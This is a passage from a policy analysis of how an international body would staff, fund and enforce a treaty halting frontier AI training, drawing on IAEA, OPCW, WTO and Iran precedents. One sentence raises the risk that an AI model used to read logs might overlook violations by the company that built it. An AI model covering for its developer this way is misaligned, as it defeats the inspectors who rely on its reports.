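In the earlier example of a company seeking approval for a run of 10²³ FLOP, a machine-learning engineer with recent experience of large models has to check the training code for techniques that aren't on the whitelist. A data-center engineer has to judge whether the power readings and network layout fit the declared work, and a chip specialist has to recognize altered hardware. Security staff have to protect the meters from tampering and the CTB's own computers from foreign intelligence services.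 Lawyers have to decide what inspectors may demand when a manager refuses them access. Everyone who visits also needs ordinary inspection skills, such as keeping records that will hold up in a dispute.

Few people combine these skills, and most of those who know frontier AI research work for the companies the CTB would inspect. The nuclear and chemical agencies together have a few hundred experienced inspectors, but their expertise is in nuclear materials and chemical weapons. Much of the world's knowledge of chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, and China might object to Taiwanese staff.

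The pay gap with AI companies makes recruitment harder. The OPCW vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* offered about $8,727 a month in 2026, or roughly $105,000 a year, for someone with an advanced degree and at least five years' experience. International officials usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, so this is worth more than a taxed salary of the same size. But OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, roughly 14 times as much. A few very large packages raise that average, though leading AI companies also commonly advertised ordinary engineering jobs at salaries above $300,000.

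The CTB wouldn't have to match these figures. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay, because some people care about the work. A halt would also end many of the best-paid jobs by banning the work itself. There is a precedent for hiring people in that position. From 1994, an international center in Moscow, funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, gave civilian research grants to tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists. But the CTB would need many of its experts before the halt began, while companies were still bidding for them. Recruits would also have to sell their shares in AI companies, since the CTB's decisions could affect their value.

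### What the existing inspectorates have

The staff numbers in this table are approximate, as is the IAEA and CTBTO money.

| Organization | Yearly budget | Staff | Inspectors | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA safeguards department | €160 million, plus voluntary contributions | 900, including contractors | 300 | Nuclear material at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations |
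| OPCW | €82.9 million in 2026, of which €33.2 million is for verification | 500 | Somewhat over 100 | Chemical plants, and the destruction of chemical weapons |
| CTBTO Preparatory Commission | $130 million | 300 | None permanent | Signals from about 300 monitoring stations; no inspections until the treaty is in force |

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, covering 190 states. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), published on the commentary site Pearls and Irritations, puts the number of inspectors at 800. That figure probably includes most of the safeguards department, since it would mean each inspector spent fewer than 18 days in the field. With 300 inspectors, the average would be about 47 days.

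None of these agencies stations staff at most of the sites it inspects. The IAEA visits a typical site a few times a year, which would be far too infrequent for a data center that could finish a banned training run in an afternoon.

### How many inspectors a halt might need

The number depends mainly on whether inspectors have to live near the data centers or can watch them from a distance. Here is a rough estimate for continuous presence, with invented but plausible assumptions:

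- Members gather their chips into 500 declared data centers.
- Two inspectors are on duty at each site day and night, so that nobody works unobserved.
- Each inspector spends 1,500 hours a year on site, after leave, training, travel and paperwork.

If each inspector covers 1,500 hours a year, filling one position around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, takes 5.84 people. Two positions at each of 500 sites would take 5,840 inspectors, nearly 20 times as many as the IAEA has.

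Remote monitoring greatly reduces the number of staff needed. Suppose one analyst is on duty at all times for every 25 sites, which takes about 120 analysts in all. Two inspectors visit each site for three days a month, and each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field. The table compares this arrangement with two compromises. In one, pairs of inspectors work weekday shifts, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. In the other, only the 50 largest sites have inspectors day and night, and the rest get monthly visits.

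| Arrangement at 500 sites | Inspectors | Remote analysts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous presence everywhere | 5,840 | 0 | 5,840 |
| Weekday shifts, with remote monitoring | 1,390 | 120 | 1,510 |
| Continuous presence at the 50 largest sites, monthly visits elsewhere, with remote monitoring | 910 | 120 | 1,030 |
| Monthly visits everywhere, with remote monitoring | 360 | 120 | 480 |

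The estimate of 360 inspectors for monthly visits is probably too low. Visits would take about 770 inspectors if each spent 47 days in the field, as at the IAEA. Every row also grows in direct proportion to the number of sites if the mix of site sizes stays the same and each analyst still watches 25 sites. A continuous presence at 5,000 sites would take 58,400 people, which is a strong practical reason for the MIRI draft's rule that small clusters must move into larger facilities.

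The third arrangement makes the most sense. An alarm from a site with 100,000 H100s is of little use if the nearest inspector is a day's flight away, but inspectors have longer to reach a smaller site. If the CTB hired one support worker for every two inspectors or analysts, and each employee cost $200,000 a year including travel, this arrangement would cost about $310 million a year, excluding sensors. That is roughly what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. Keeping inspectors at every site continuously would cost about $1.75 billion a year.

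These savings would come late, though. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first, and fewer inspections to be needed once engineers have developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring. The CTB would therefore need the most staff in its first years, when it would have the fewest. Existing AI models could read some of the code and logs, but the CTB would have to be sure that a model built by a company under inspection wasn't overlooking that company's violations.

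### Where the staff could come from

Career staff depend least on outsiders, because someone who expects to spend 25 years at an agency has little reason to please a future employer. They also remember how a government explained itself in the past. But their technical knowledge goes out of date, especially quickly in AI. For example, an engineer who left industry in 2019 had probably never seen a model that could hold a conversation.

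The OPCW, which calls itself a "non-career organisation", avoids this by limiting professional staff to seven years in total. Its inspectors start on two-year contracts. A CTB with a thousand inspectors and the same limit would have to replace at least 140 of them every year. This turnover would keep the inspectors' knowledge current, but many would spend their last year looking for work in the small industry they were still inspecting. A waiting period before they could join an AI company would help, if the CTB paid them during it.

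Borrowing experts is much faster than recruiting them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. Governments lent it specialists and kept paying most of them, and its inspectors were in Iraq about two months later. No permanent agency could have recruited weapons designers so quickly. But borrowed staff depend on their own governments for promotion, and American intelligence used UNSCOM for its own purposes. When the Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it made the new body's inspectors employees of the United Nations.

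The MIRI draft has some of this dependence, since the inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China. That is tolerable when each side's inspectors openly watch the other's. It would be much worse if the supposedly neutral CTB staff were also on loan from those two governments, because members outside the council would have nobody to rely on.

The IAEA gets considerable help from government support programs. The United States started the first in 1977, and more than 20 governments now run them. The programs develop instruments, train inspectors and send "cost-free experts", specialists whose salaries the donor pays. They also give donors a say in which tools the agency has. If one country's laboratory designed the CTB's power meters, for example, other members would wonder whether that country also knew how to fool the meters, so engineers from at least one rival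 country should test every device.

The CTB could also buy expertise from laboratories and national AI security institutes. The OPCW sends samples to national laboratories that pass regular proficiency tests, and sends important samples to at least two. The IAEA has a similar network and removes labels that would identify a sample's country of origin. A half-trained AI model is harder to disguise because its training data would often reveal the country. An institute that tested the model might also pass what it learned to its own government. The CTB could keep the model in its own facility and invite testers from two rival institutes to work there. Such contracts suit occasional, difficult questions better than daily monitoring.

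The best combination would probably be a permanent core of inspectors and security staff, with machine-learning specialists on fixed terms. Borrowed experts could fill gaps in the first few years if the CTB paid them and no country supplied more than a small share of them.

### Hiring before the treaty takes effect

International recruitment is slow. Applications for the OPCW inspector jobs closed on 22 February 2026, and the successful candidates were due to start nearly six months later, on 17 August. In its July 2025 report on readiness for challenge inspections, the OPCW counted 11 new inspectors who had completed their initial training. The OPCW is replacing people rather than expanding, so it could presumably train more, but a halt would need hundreds at once. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to gather and register their chips. An agency that only started advertising jobs on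 the day the treaty took effect wouldn't have inspectors by the time the registers arrived.

For both the chemical and test-ban treaties, states dealt with this by setting up a preparatory commission. The chemical one began work in The Hague in 1993, four years before the Convention took effect. Its staff wrote the inspection manuals, chose and tested equipment, and set up a laboratory and equipment store. They put off hiring most of the inspectors until the 65th country ratified in October 1996, which meant the Convention would take effect 180 days later, at the end of April 1997. Recruits then trained for several months, partly at sites that member states provided, and inspections began in June.

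The test-ban commission has had to prepare for much longer. Governments have paid it yearly dues since the 1990s for a treaty that still isn't in force, which it has used to build most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. It can't inspect anyone yet, so it trains specialists whose governments would release them when needed, rather than employing inspectors. In 2014 it shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan for a five-week practice inspection. The commission now has tested procedures and a list of trained people, for far less than an idle inspectorate would cost.

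A hiring delay like the chemical commission's would be risky for a halt because the CTB would need many specialists. A preparatory body could start work during the MIRI draft's third stage, when the United States and China test verification methods, and train a few hundred people in data centers whose owners volunteered. Inspectors could learn there how often a power meter raises a false alarm. If the treaty then failed, governments would have wasted perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and national regulators could still hire the trained staff.

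### Dues and late payment

Most treaty organizations rely on assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based mainly on each member's national income. Every member pays something, so every member has a stake in the organization, but the largest economies pay most of the total. Together, the United States and China owe 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, about $250 million a year, and Pearls and Irritations reports that both have increasingly paid late.

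The European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency's director-general told the board in June 2026 that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. The OPCW also ran short of money that autumn. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. By late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of US arrears, according to a Reuters report, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and work on destroying banned munitions in Syria was at risk.

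Washington's reported limits on funding for two WMD verification agencies don't seem to stem from hostility to the inspectors. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing American national security. A government can value an inspectorate and still fail to fund it, so fear of superintelligence may not be enough to keep a verification secretariat funded.

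Reserves have been too small to help much. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) set a target of €8 million to €9 million for the fund that covers gaps in its cash. That is less than half of the nearly €21 million needed to cover a quarter of the 2026 budget. The same decision called on 32 member states to clear their arrears. Dues that arrive late often can't pay for the work they were meant for, because the year is over, and they have historically made up most of the OPCW's surpluses. The OPCW ended 2023 with €3.4 million unspent, and its members didn't decide what to do with it until November 2025.

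Even governments that pay on time often refuse to let budgets rise with prices. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India noted that the organization had planned 210 chemical industry inspections for 2026, compared with 241 per year before the COVID-19 pandemic. India urged the secretariat to return to 241, but also praised it for keeping within "zero nominal growth", a budget that stays the same in cash while inflation reduces what it buys.

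Agencies fill funding gaps with voluntary contributions, which let donors pick what they pay for. The OPCW's members decided to fund its work in Syria primarily with voluntary money. In 2001 the United States stopped paying for the test-ban commission's preparations for on-site inspections but kept funding its sensors. In a halt, a government could similarly pay for satellites that watch other countries and neglect the inspectors in its own data centers.

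### The MIRI draft's two payers

Under the MIRI draft, only members of the Executive Council owe dues, in shares that the council sets. Either the United States or China could easily afford the whole $310 million, but relying on so few payers is risky. If the two paid equal shares and one stopped, the CTB would lose half its regular income, twice the proportion that brought the OPCW to a standstill. Either could also block the budget, since adopting it takes consensus. A government could therefore stop inspections without openly vetoing them, by cutting off the inspectors' funding.

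Article III sets no penalty for unpaid dues, and the usual one, suspending the debtor's vote, would be hard to apply. An IAEA member loses its vote once it owes about two years' dues, and Pearls and Irritations argues that this has been enough to prevent prolonged default, though evidently not late payment. In a two-member council, the same penalty would leave the debtor's rival in sole charge, and neither superpower would sign a treaty that allowed this.

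Dues from all members would spread the risk a little, but dues based on national income would still make the United States and China the largest payers. A levy on chips or computing could spread it further. If members had registered 20 million H100-equivalents, a yearly fee of about $15 on each would raise the $310 million, a tiny charge on a chip that cost around $31,000 in 2025. Charging according to what an organization oversees has precedents. The International Maritime Organization bases most of each country's dues on the size of its merchant fleet, and countries with chemical weapons reimburse the OPCW for the cost of verifying their destruction. A United Nations program used 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue to fund the inspectors who returned there in 2002.

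If governments collected the levy, they could withhold it as easily as dues. The CTB would do better to collect it directly from the few manufacturers and the data-center operators, and to approve a transfer of chips only after the owner had paid. With a fixed fee, the CTB's income would rise with the number of chips in the world, so its managers might be reluctant to recommend fewer. Adjusting the fee each year to raise a fixed budget would remove most of this conflict of interest.

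A levy would take time to set up, and either superpower could order its companies not to pay. Before the treaty took effect, the United States and China could also put a year's budget into a reserve that the director-general could draw on without the council's approval. If one of them stopped paying, the reserve and the other country's share could keep inspectors at their posts for up to two years while the remaining members looked for money elsewhere.

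## Settling disputes and answering violations

If inspectors report what looks like cheating, governments have to decide what happened, whether it broke the treaty, and how to respond. These decisions call for different skills, though debates about enforcement often treat them as one. Engineers can establish what a data center computed, and lawyers can say whether the treaty allowed it. The response is a political choice, because sanctions and military strikes also harm the countries that carry them out.

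People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the treaty. For example, a company might get approval to train a model with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, stop, and then train it with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP on a mixture of general and medical texts. If this counts as a single run, it is legal under the MIRI draft, because the total is below the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second stage counts as further training of an existing model, it used twice the limit of 10²³ FLOP. Article II separates the two at the point where a model starts adapting to a particular task or field, which is hard to identify when the texts are mixed. Even if it was a breach, governments might only want the company to delete the model.

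In *A Narrow Path*, the tribunal would decide whether there was a breach. The international commission would presumably supply the facts, and national governments would enforce the ruling. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides the work similarly among its agency, adjudication mechanism and council. In the MIRI draft, the CTB gathers facts when the Executive Council asks for them, and the council decides whether there was a breach and how to respond.

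*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests leaving most cases against companies to national courts. An international agency would step in only when a state was suspected of breaking the rules or failing to enforce them. National courts could also ask the agency about new questions of principle, as courts in the European Union ask the European Court of Justice. This procedure would suit the case of the company with the two-stage run, since one answer could settle the rule's meaning everywhere. But a government's own courts might be unable or unwilling to stop its secret project, so the procedure would not work there.

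### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Article XI lets any member raise a concern about another by notifying that member's government, the director-general and the council. The government then has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the member can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may have the CTB compile documents, and it may hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Article XI sets no deadline for any of this. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or restrictions, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

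A government can also take protective action without a recommendation. Under Article XII, it needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the government must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets, its reasons and the conditions for stopping, though it may wait until security permits. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against action that meets these requirements.

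The council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before using force. But in the most important cases a ruling might never come, because a finding of violation presumably needs the council's usual consensus, and Articles III, XI and XII do not require a member to recuse itself from its own case. If the CTB reported a banned run in an American data center, the United States could block the finding and every penalty that depends on it. If China mistakenly bombed a data center in a third country, it could block a finding that the strike was unjustified.

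As with challenge inspections, either superpower could also protect an ally, so the council could in practice penalize only countries that neither wanted to protect. A recusal rule alone would leave the accused country's main rival to decide the case. Either someone outside the council has to decide whether a violation occurred, or the council needs many more members.

### Iran and the IAEA Board

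IAEA inspectors report the facts, the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council can impose penalties. Iran has been through this process twice.

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. On 24 September 2005, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 countries abstaining, including Russia and China. It delayed reporting the case to the Security Council while European governments negotiated.

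Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006. In February the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favor. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed the first sanctions in December, 15 months after the board had found Iran in noncompliance. Three more rounds followed by 2010. Iran continued to expand its program and had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal limited the program in return for sanctions relief.

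The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits a year later. On 12 June 2025, the board again found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The UN sanctions returned that September through an unusual "snapback" rule. After a complaint, they would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, although they refused to recognize the result.

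In June 2026, the board demanded access to the nuclear sites and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). On 1 September, the agency reported that it could not verify the state of the sites or the material in them and that Iran was still refusing to engage. On 9 September, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

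The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Security Council action unlikely because any new penalty would need Russian and Chinese consent. Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In October, the Arms Control Association reported that talks with the United States remained stalled.

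The board reached a finding both times because no member could veto it. The Security Council acted in 2006 because the great powers broadly agreed, and by 2026 they no longer did. A halt treaty that left penalties to the Security Council would depend on the same agreement. The snapback rule is a useful alternative because governments choose the penalty while they still agree. A halt treaty could likewise specify that a finding of violation automatically suspends chip deliveries to the violating country until it complies.

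Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes damaged the facilities, but inspectors lost access to the sites and still could not account for the nuclear material more than a year later. Bombing a data center could also leave other governments unsure how many chips had survived and where they were. The strikes began a day after a finding by the inspectors' agency. Whether or not the finding prompted them, that timing gives the next government under suspicion less reason to let inspectors in.

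### Syria and the OPCW

OPCW staff investigating attacks in Syria could at first say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A 2018 vote changed this, and the director-general then set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which reports what it has "reasonable grounds to believe". The team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments still have to decide that.

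The team's first report covered three attacks in March 2017. In response, the council set Syria a 90-day deadline, which it missed. In April 2021, the full membership voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organization. No member had lost those rights before.

The penalty came four years after the attacks and was too weak to make Assad give up his hidden weapons. The investigation was more useful because the team published its evidence and reasoning, so a government that doubted the council's vote could check the grounds for it. Under the MIRI draft, the CTB could write an equally thorough report, but the accused superpower could keep the council from acting on it. The director-general should at least have to publish the CTB's findings of fact, with secret details removed, whether or not the council agrees.

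### Private talks between the superpowers

The closest precedent for a two-member council is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It met in private, had no judges, and could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

The commission handled small problems well. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted there that they were late dismantling some old missile launchers, and they caught up within months. The United States changed the shelters over some of its missile silos after Soviet complaints. Privacy helped because neither government had to confess in public.

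A serious violation took much longer to resolve. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outward. Soviet officials said for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and agreed to dismantle it only in 1989, when relations had improved. The United States could tolerate the delay because the radar never entered service. Six years would be too long to wait for an explanation of a secret training run. A halt could therefore use private talks for late registers and faulty meters, but it would need a faster process for a suspected run.

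### What happened to international courts

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can act quickly. In March 1999, Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen. Within a day, the court ordered the United States to delay the execution, but Arizona executed him anyway. Full judgments usually take years, and the court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states refer disputes to the ICJ, but only by mutual consent.

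Governments do obey some international rulings that require major concessions. Libya withdrew from a disputed strip of land in 1994, months after the International Court of Justice (ICJ) awarded it to Chad. But the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a halt, have both defied international rulings on security. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the decision void.

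The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an example of a dispute system that improved on its predecessor but still failed. Before 1995, under the earlier world trade agreement, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. The MIRI draft's consensus rule would give an accused superpower the same veto. Under the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal to a standing body of seven judges. If the loser then failed to comply, the winner could impose tariffs up to a level that arbitrators set.

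Appointing the appeal judges still required consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019, there were fewer than the three judges needed to hear an appeal. A losing government could then stop a ruling by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case. China, the European Union and others set up a voluntary arbitration system for appeals among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join.

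| Body | Who decides whether there was a breach | Who decides the response | Can the accused state block a finding alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | Executive Council | Executive Council or individual states | Yes, if it is on the council |
| IAEA | Board, by majority | Board and Security Council | No |
| OPCW | Council or full membership, by two-thirds | The same bodies; serious cases can go to the UN | No |
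| Standing Consultative Commission | Both superpowers together | Each superpower | Yes |
| ICJ | Judges | The parties; Security Council if the loser refuses to comply | Only by withholding consent to the case |
| WTO | Panel, then appeal judges | The winner, within limits set by arbitrators | Yes, since the appeals body stopped working |

### Whether a halt needs a tribunal

Impartiality is the main argument for a tribunal. Judges from countries outside the dispute have less to gain from a particular ruling than the US or Chinese government. They also have to give reasons, which lets other governments decide whether a finding deserves their support. After several cases, the rulings would form a body of precedent, so a company planning a two-stage training run could check how the judges had ruled on the previous one.

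Judges can act before they finish a case, as the ICJ did with its one-day order, which helps answer the fair objection that they would be too slow. A small panel could decide within a week whether to keep a temporary stop by the CTB in force, and take longer over the final ruling.

Secret evidence is harder to deal with. The proof of a hidden training run might come from an agent inside the project, and no intelligence service would give the accused government a file that could expose that agent. If the judges relied on the file without showing it to the accused, the hearing would be unfair and the ruling easy to reject. British courts use security-cleared "special advocates", who can see secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who can't. An international version would need advocates whom both superpowers trusted, and there might be none. It would be better to use intelligence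 only to choose a site for inspection, and have the judges rule on what the inspectors found. The judges could treat an unexplained refusal to admit inspectors as evidence against the government.

As critics also point out, a tribunal can't enforce its rulings, but neither the IAEA Board nor the MIRI council would have an army. A ruling would still make it easier for governments to impose sanctions together, even if the losing party ignored it.

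The best division would have the CTB establish the facts, a tribunal decide whether there was a breach, and the council decide most penalties. The United States and China would lose the power to block a finding against themselves but could still veto a recommendation to use force. This would ask much less of them than letting other countries vote on strikes against them. They might still refuse, since the United States rejected the Nicaragua ruling and China rejected the South China Sea ruling. If they did, the next best choice would be an enlarged council that made findings by majority vote, like the IAEA Board.

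The treaty would also have to prevent a government from shutting down the tribunal by blocking the appointment of judges, as happened to the WTO's appeals body. Members could agree on a list of perhaps 30 judges before the treaty took effect and choose the panel for each case by lot, leaving out nationals of the countries involved. Judges would stay on the list until their successors were appointed.

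### Whether the UN Charter allows pre-emptive force

Article 2 of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. The two main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorizes and self-defense under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later is a much weaker case for it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

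In Article XII of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may make it necessary to act first. The precedents they cite include the 1998 bombing of Iraq and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in what was reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation. They add that states will protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that clear rules make the threat of force more credible and help prevent its misuse.

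These precedents show that powerful states use force this way, but not that doing so is lawful. Nobody officially claimed that Stuxnet was self-defense. The United States and Britain justified the 1998 bombing mainly by citing earlier Security Council resolutions on Iraq, and Russia and China rejected that argument.

Consent is a better legal argument, at least for members. By signing, they would agree in advance not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. But the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict, and lawyers dispute whether a government can consent years ahead to an attack it opposes at the time. Article XII also covers countries that never joined and so never consented. The legal objection to striking non-members without Security Council approval is therefore largely right.

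The practical part of the reply is stronger. Article 2 is unlikely to stop a government that expects a rival's project to kill its population. Written limits might restrain that government a little, and a duty to publish its reasons would let others judge them. But written permission can become a pretext. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone in Cyprus, but only to restore the constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft's ban on occupation is clearer, but a superpower that broke it could veto the council's finding.

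The treaty should therefore require a tribunal finding before any use of force, except when even a few days' delay would be too long. The exception would cover some of the most dangerous cases, and the attacker would decide when it applied, so the tribunal, rather than the council, should also review the attack afterwards.

Reducing the need for force would be better still. Under Article XV, a country that leaves the agreement must first hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members may take protective action against it afterwards. Since a departing government could refuse to give up its chips, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep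 running, or members could put important data centers in third countries. A government that accepts a switch in its own data centers has consented to its use, so using it is much easier to defend legally than an airstrike, and it kills nobody directly. Switches could not shut off chips at a hidden site, though, so members would still face the hardest decisions about force.

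## Inside or outside the United Nations

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, which is a problem for a halt that has to stop everyone. If the UN Security Council orders sanctions, however, every UN member has to apply them, including countries that never signed the treaty. The Council can also authorize force that would otherwise be unlawful. An organization running a halt would therefore benefit from being able to bring cases to the Council, which it could do without being part of the UN.

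### The legal forms

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members vote, and the fifteen-member Security Council can each create an organ by resolution, without a new treaty. The Assembly created UNICEF, the children's fund, this way. The Assembly can only recommend action to governments, so its organ couldn't make a country admit inspectors. The Security Council can order a country to admit its organ's inspectors, as it did in the 1990s when it required Iraq to open its sites to UNSCOM.

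Governments create a specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), through its own treaty. The agency then signs an agreement with the UN that makes it part of the UN system. It has its own members and adopts its own budget, though the General Assembly may comment on its administrative spending.

The IAEA and the OPCW each have their own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement with the UN, but neither is a UN specialized agency. Their treaties let them take a serious case straight to the Security Council. The IAEA's Statute also requires it to report to the General Assembly every year.

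The MIRI draft describes a coalition body with no formal link to the UN. Its members create it by signing the treaty, and its two-state council controls the money.

| Form | Who creates it | Who controls the budget | Who may join | How a case reaches the Security Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly organ (UNICEF) | The Assembly, by vote | The Assembly or voluntary donors | UN members take part through the Assembly | Through the Assembly or the Secretary-General |
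| Security Council organ (UNSCOM) | The Council, if no permanent member vetoes it | The UN, often with special funding | It has no members of its own | It reports to the Council |
| Specialized agency (WHO) | States, by treaty, then an agreement with the UN | Its own members | States that its treaty admits, including some outside the UN | Usually when the Council asks for help |
| Autonomous body with a UN agreement (IAEA, OPCW) | States, by treaty, then an agreement with the UN | Its own members | States that its treaty admits, including some outside the UN | It can report the case itself |
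| Coalition body (MIRI draft) | The United States, China and other states that sign | The Executive Council | States that accept the treaty | A member government raises it |

### Membership and legitimacy

The UN's main attraction is that nearly every country already belongs. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took part in none of the main international efforts to govern AI. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject binding limits if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

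His remedy is for countries to negotiate a bargain at the UN. They would accept a few binding rules on loss of control over AI and on its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and in return they would get funded access to AI, including open models and shared regional computing centers. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise.

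Stauffacher's rules would be much less restrictive than a halt. They would start at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, at least a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and would apply only to systems that had also shown capabilities well beyond earlier ones.

His own precedent is also better evidence for starting with a small group than with the UN's 193 governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banking rules to each country. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which developed those standards, are not UN bodies. Their members are central banks and regulators from a few dozen places, but many countries without a seat follow the Basel rules anyway.

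Legitimacy matters more when a decision hurts countries that had no part in it. In June 2026, attacks hit large data centers in the Gulf, and Stauffacher reports that the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighboring states outside the conflict. The MIRI draft would allow strikes on data centers as a last resort, and only its Executive Council would review them. A government whose banks stopped working because of such a strike could fairly question why two other countries had that power.

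### Binding powers and vetoes

The Security Council can also make rules that bind every country. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It bound India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution could require all countries to register their large chip clusters, years before all of them had ratified a treaty. But the committee for Resolution 1540 reads governments' reports and has no inspectors, and many countries have been slow to pass the laws.

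The usual objection to relying on the Security Council is that a permanent member can veto its decisions. A panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea for fifteen years under a mandate that the Council had to renew annually. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team that October. The team can publish evidence, but it doesn't speak for the UN.

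The inspectors should have their own treaty, whatever role the Security Council plays in enforcement, so that they don't need the Council's permission each year to keep working. As defenders of the UN can point out, the MIRI draft has vetoes too. Moving a halt outside the UN would remove the Russian, British and French vetoes but leave the American and Chinese ones, which are the most likely to matter. The three extra vetoes could still do damage when Washington and Beijing agreed, however, as the North Korean case shows.

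### Speed and money

UN negotiations can be very slow. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN-backed convention in 2014. In late September 2026, ministers and UN officials in New York were still calling for treaty negotiations to start, according to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI and other technologies.

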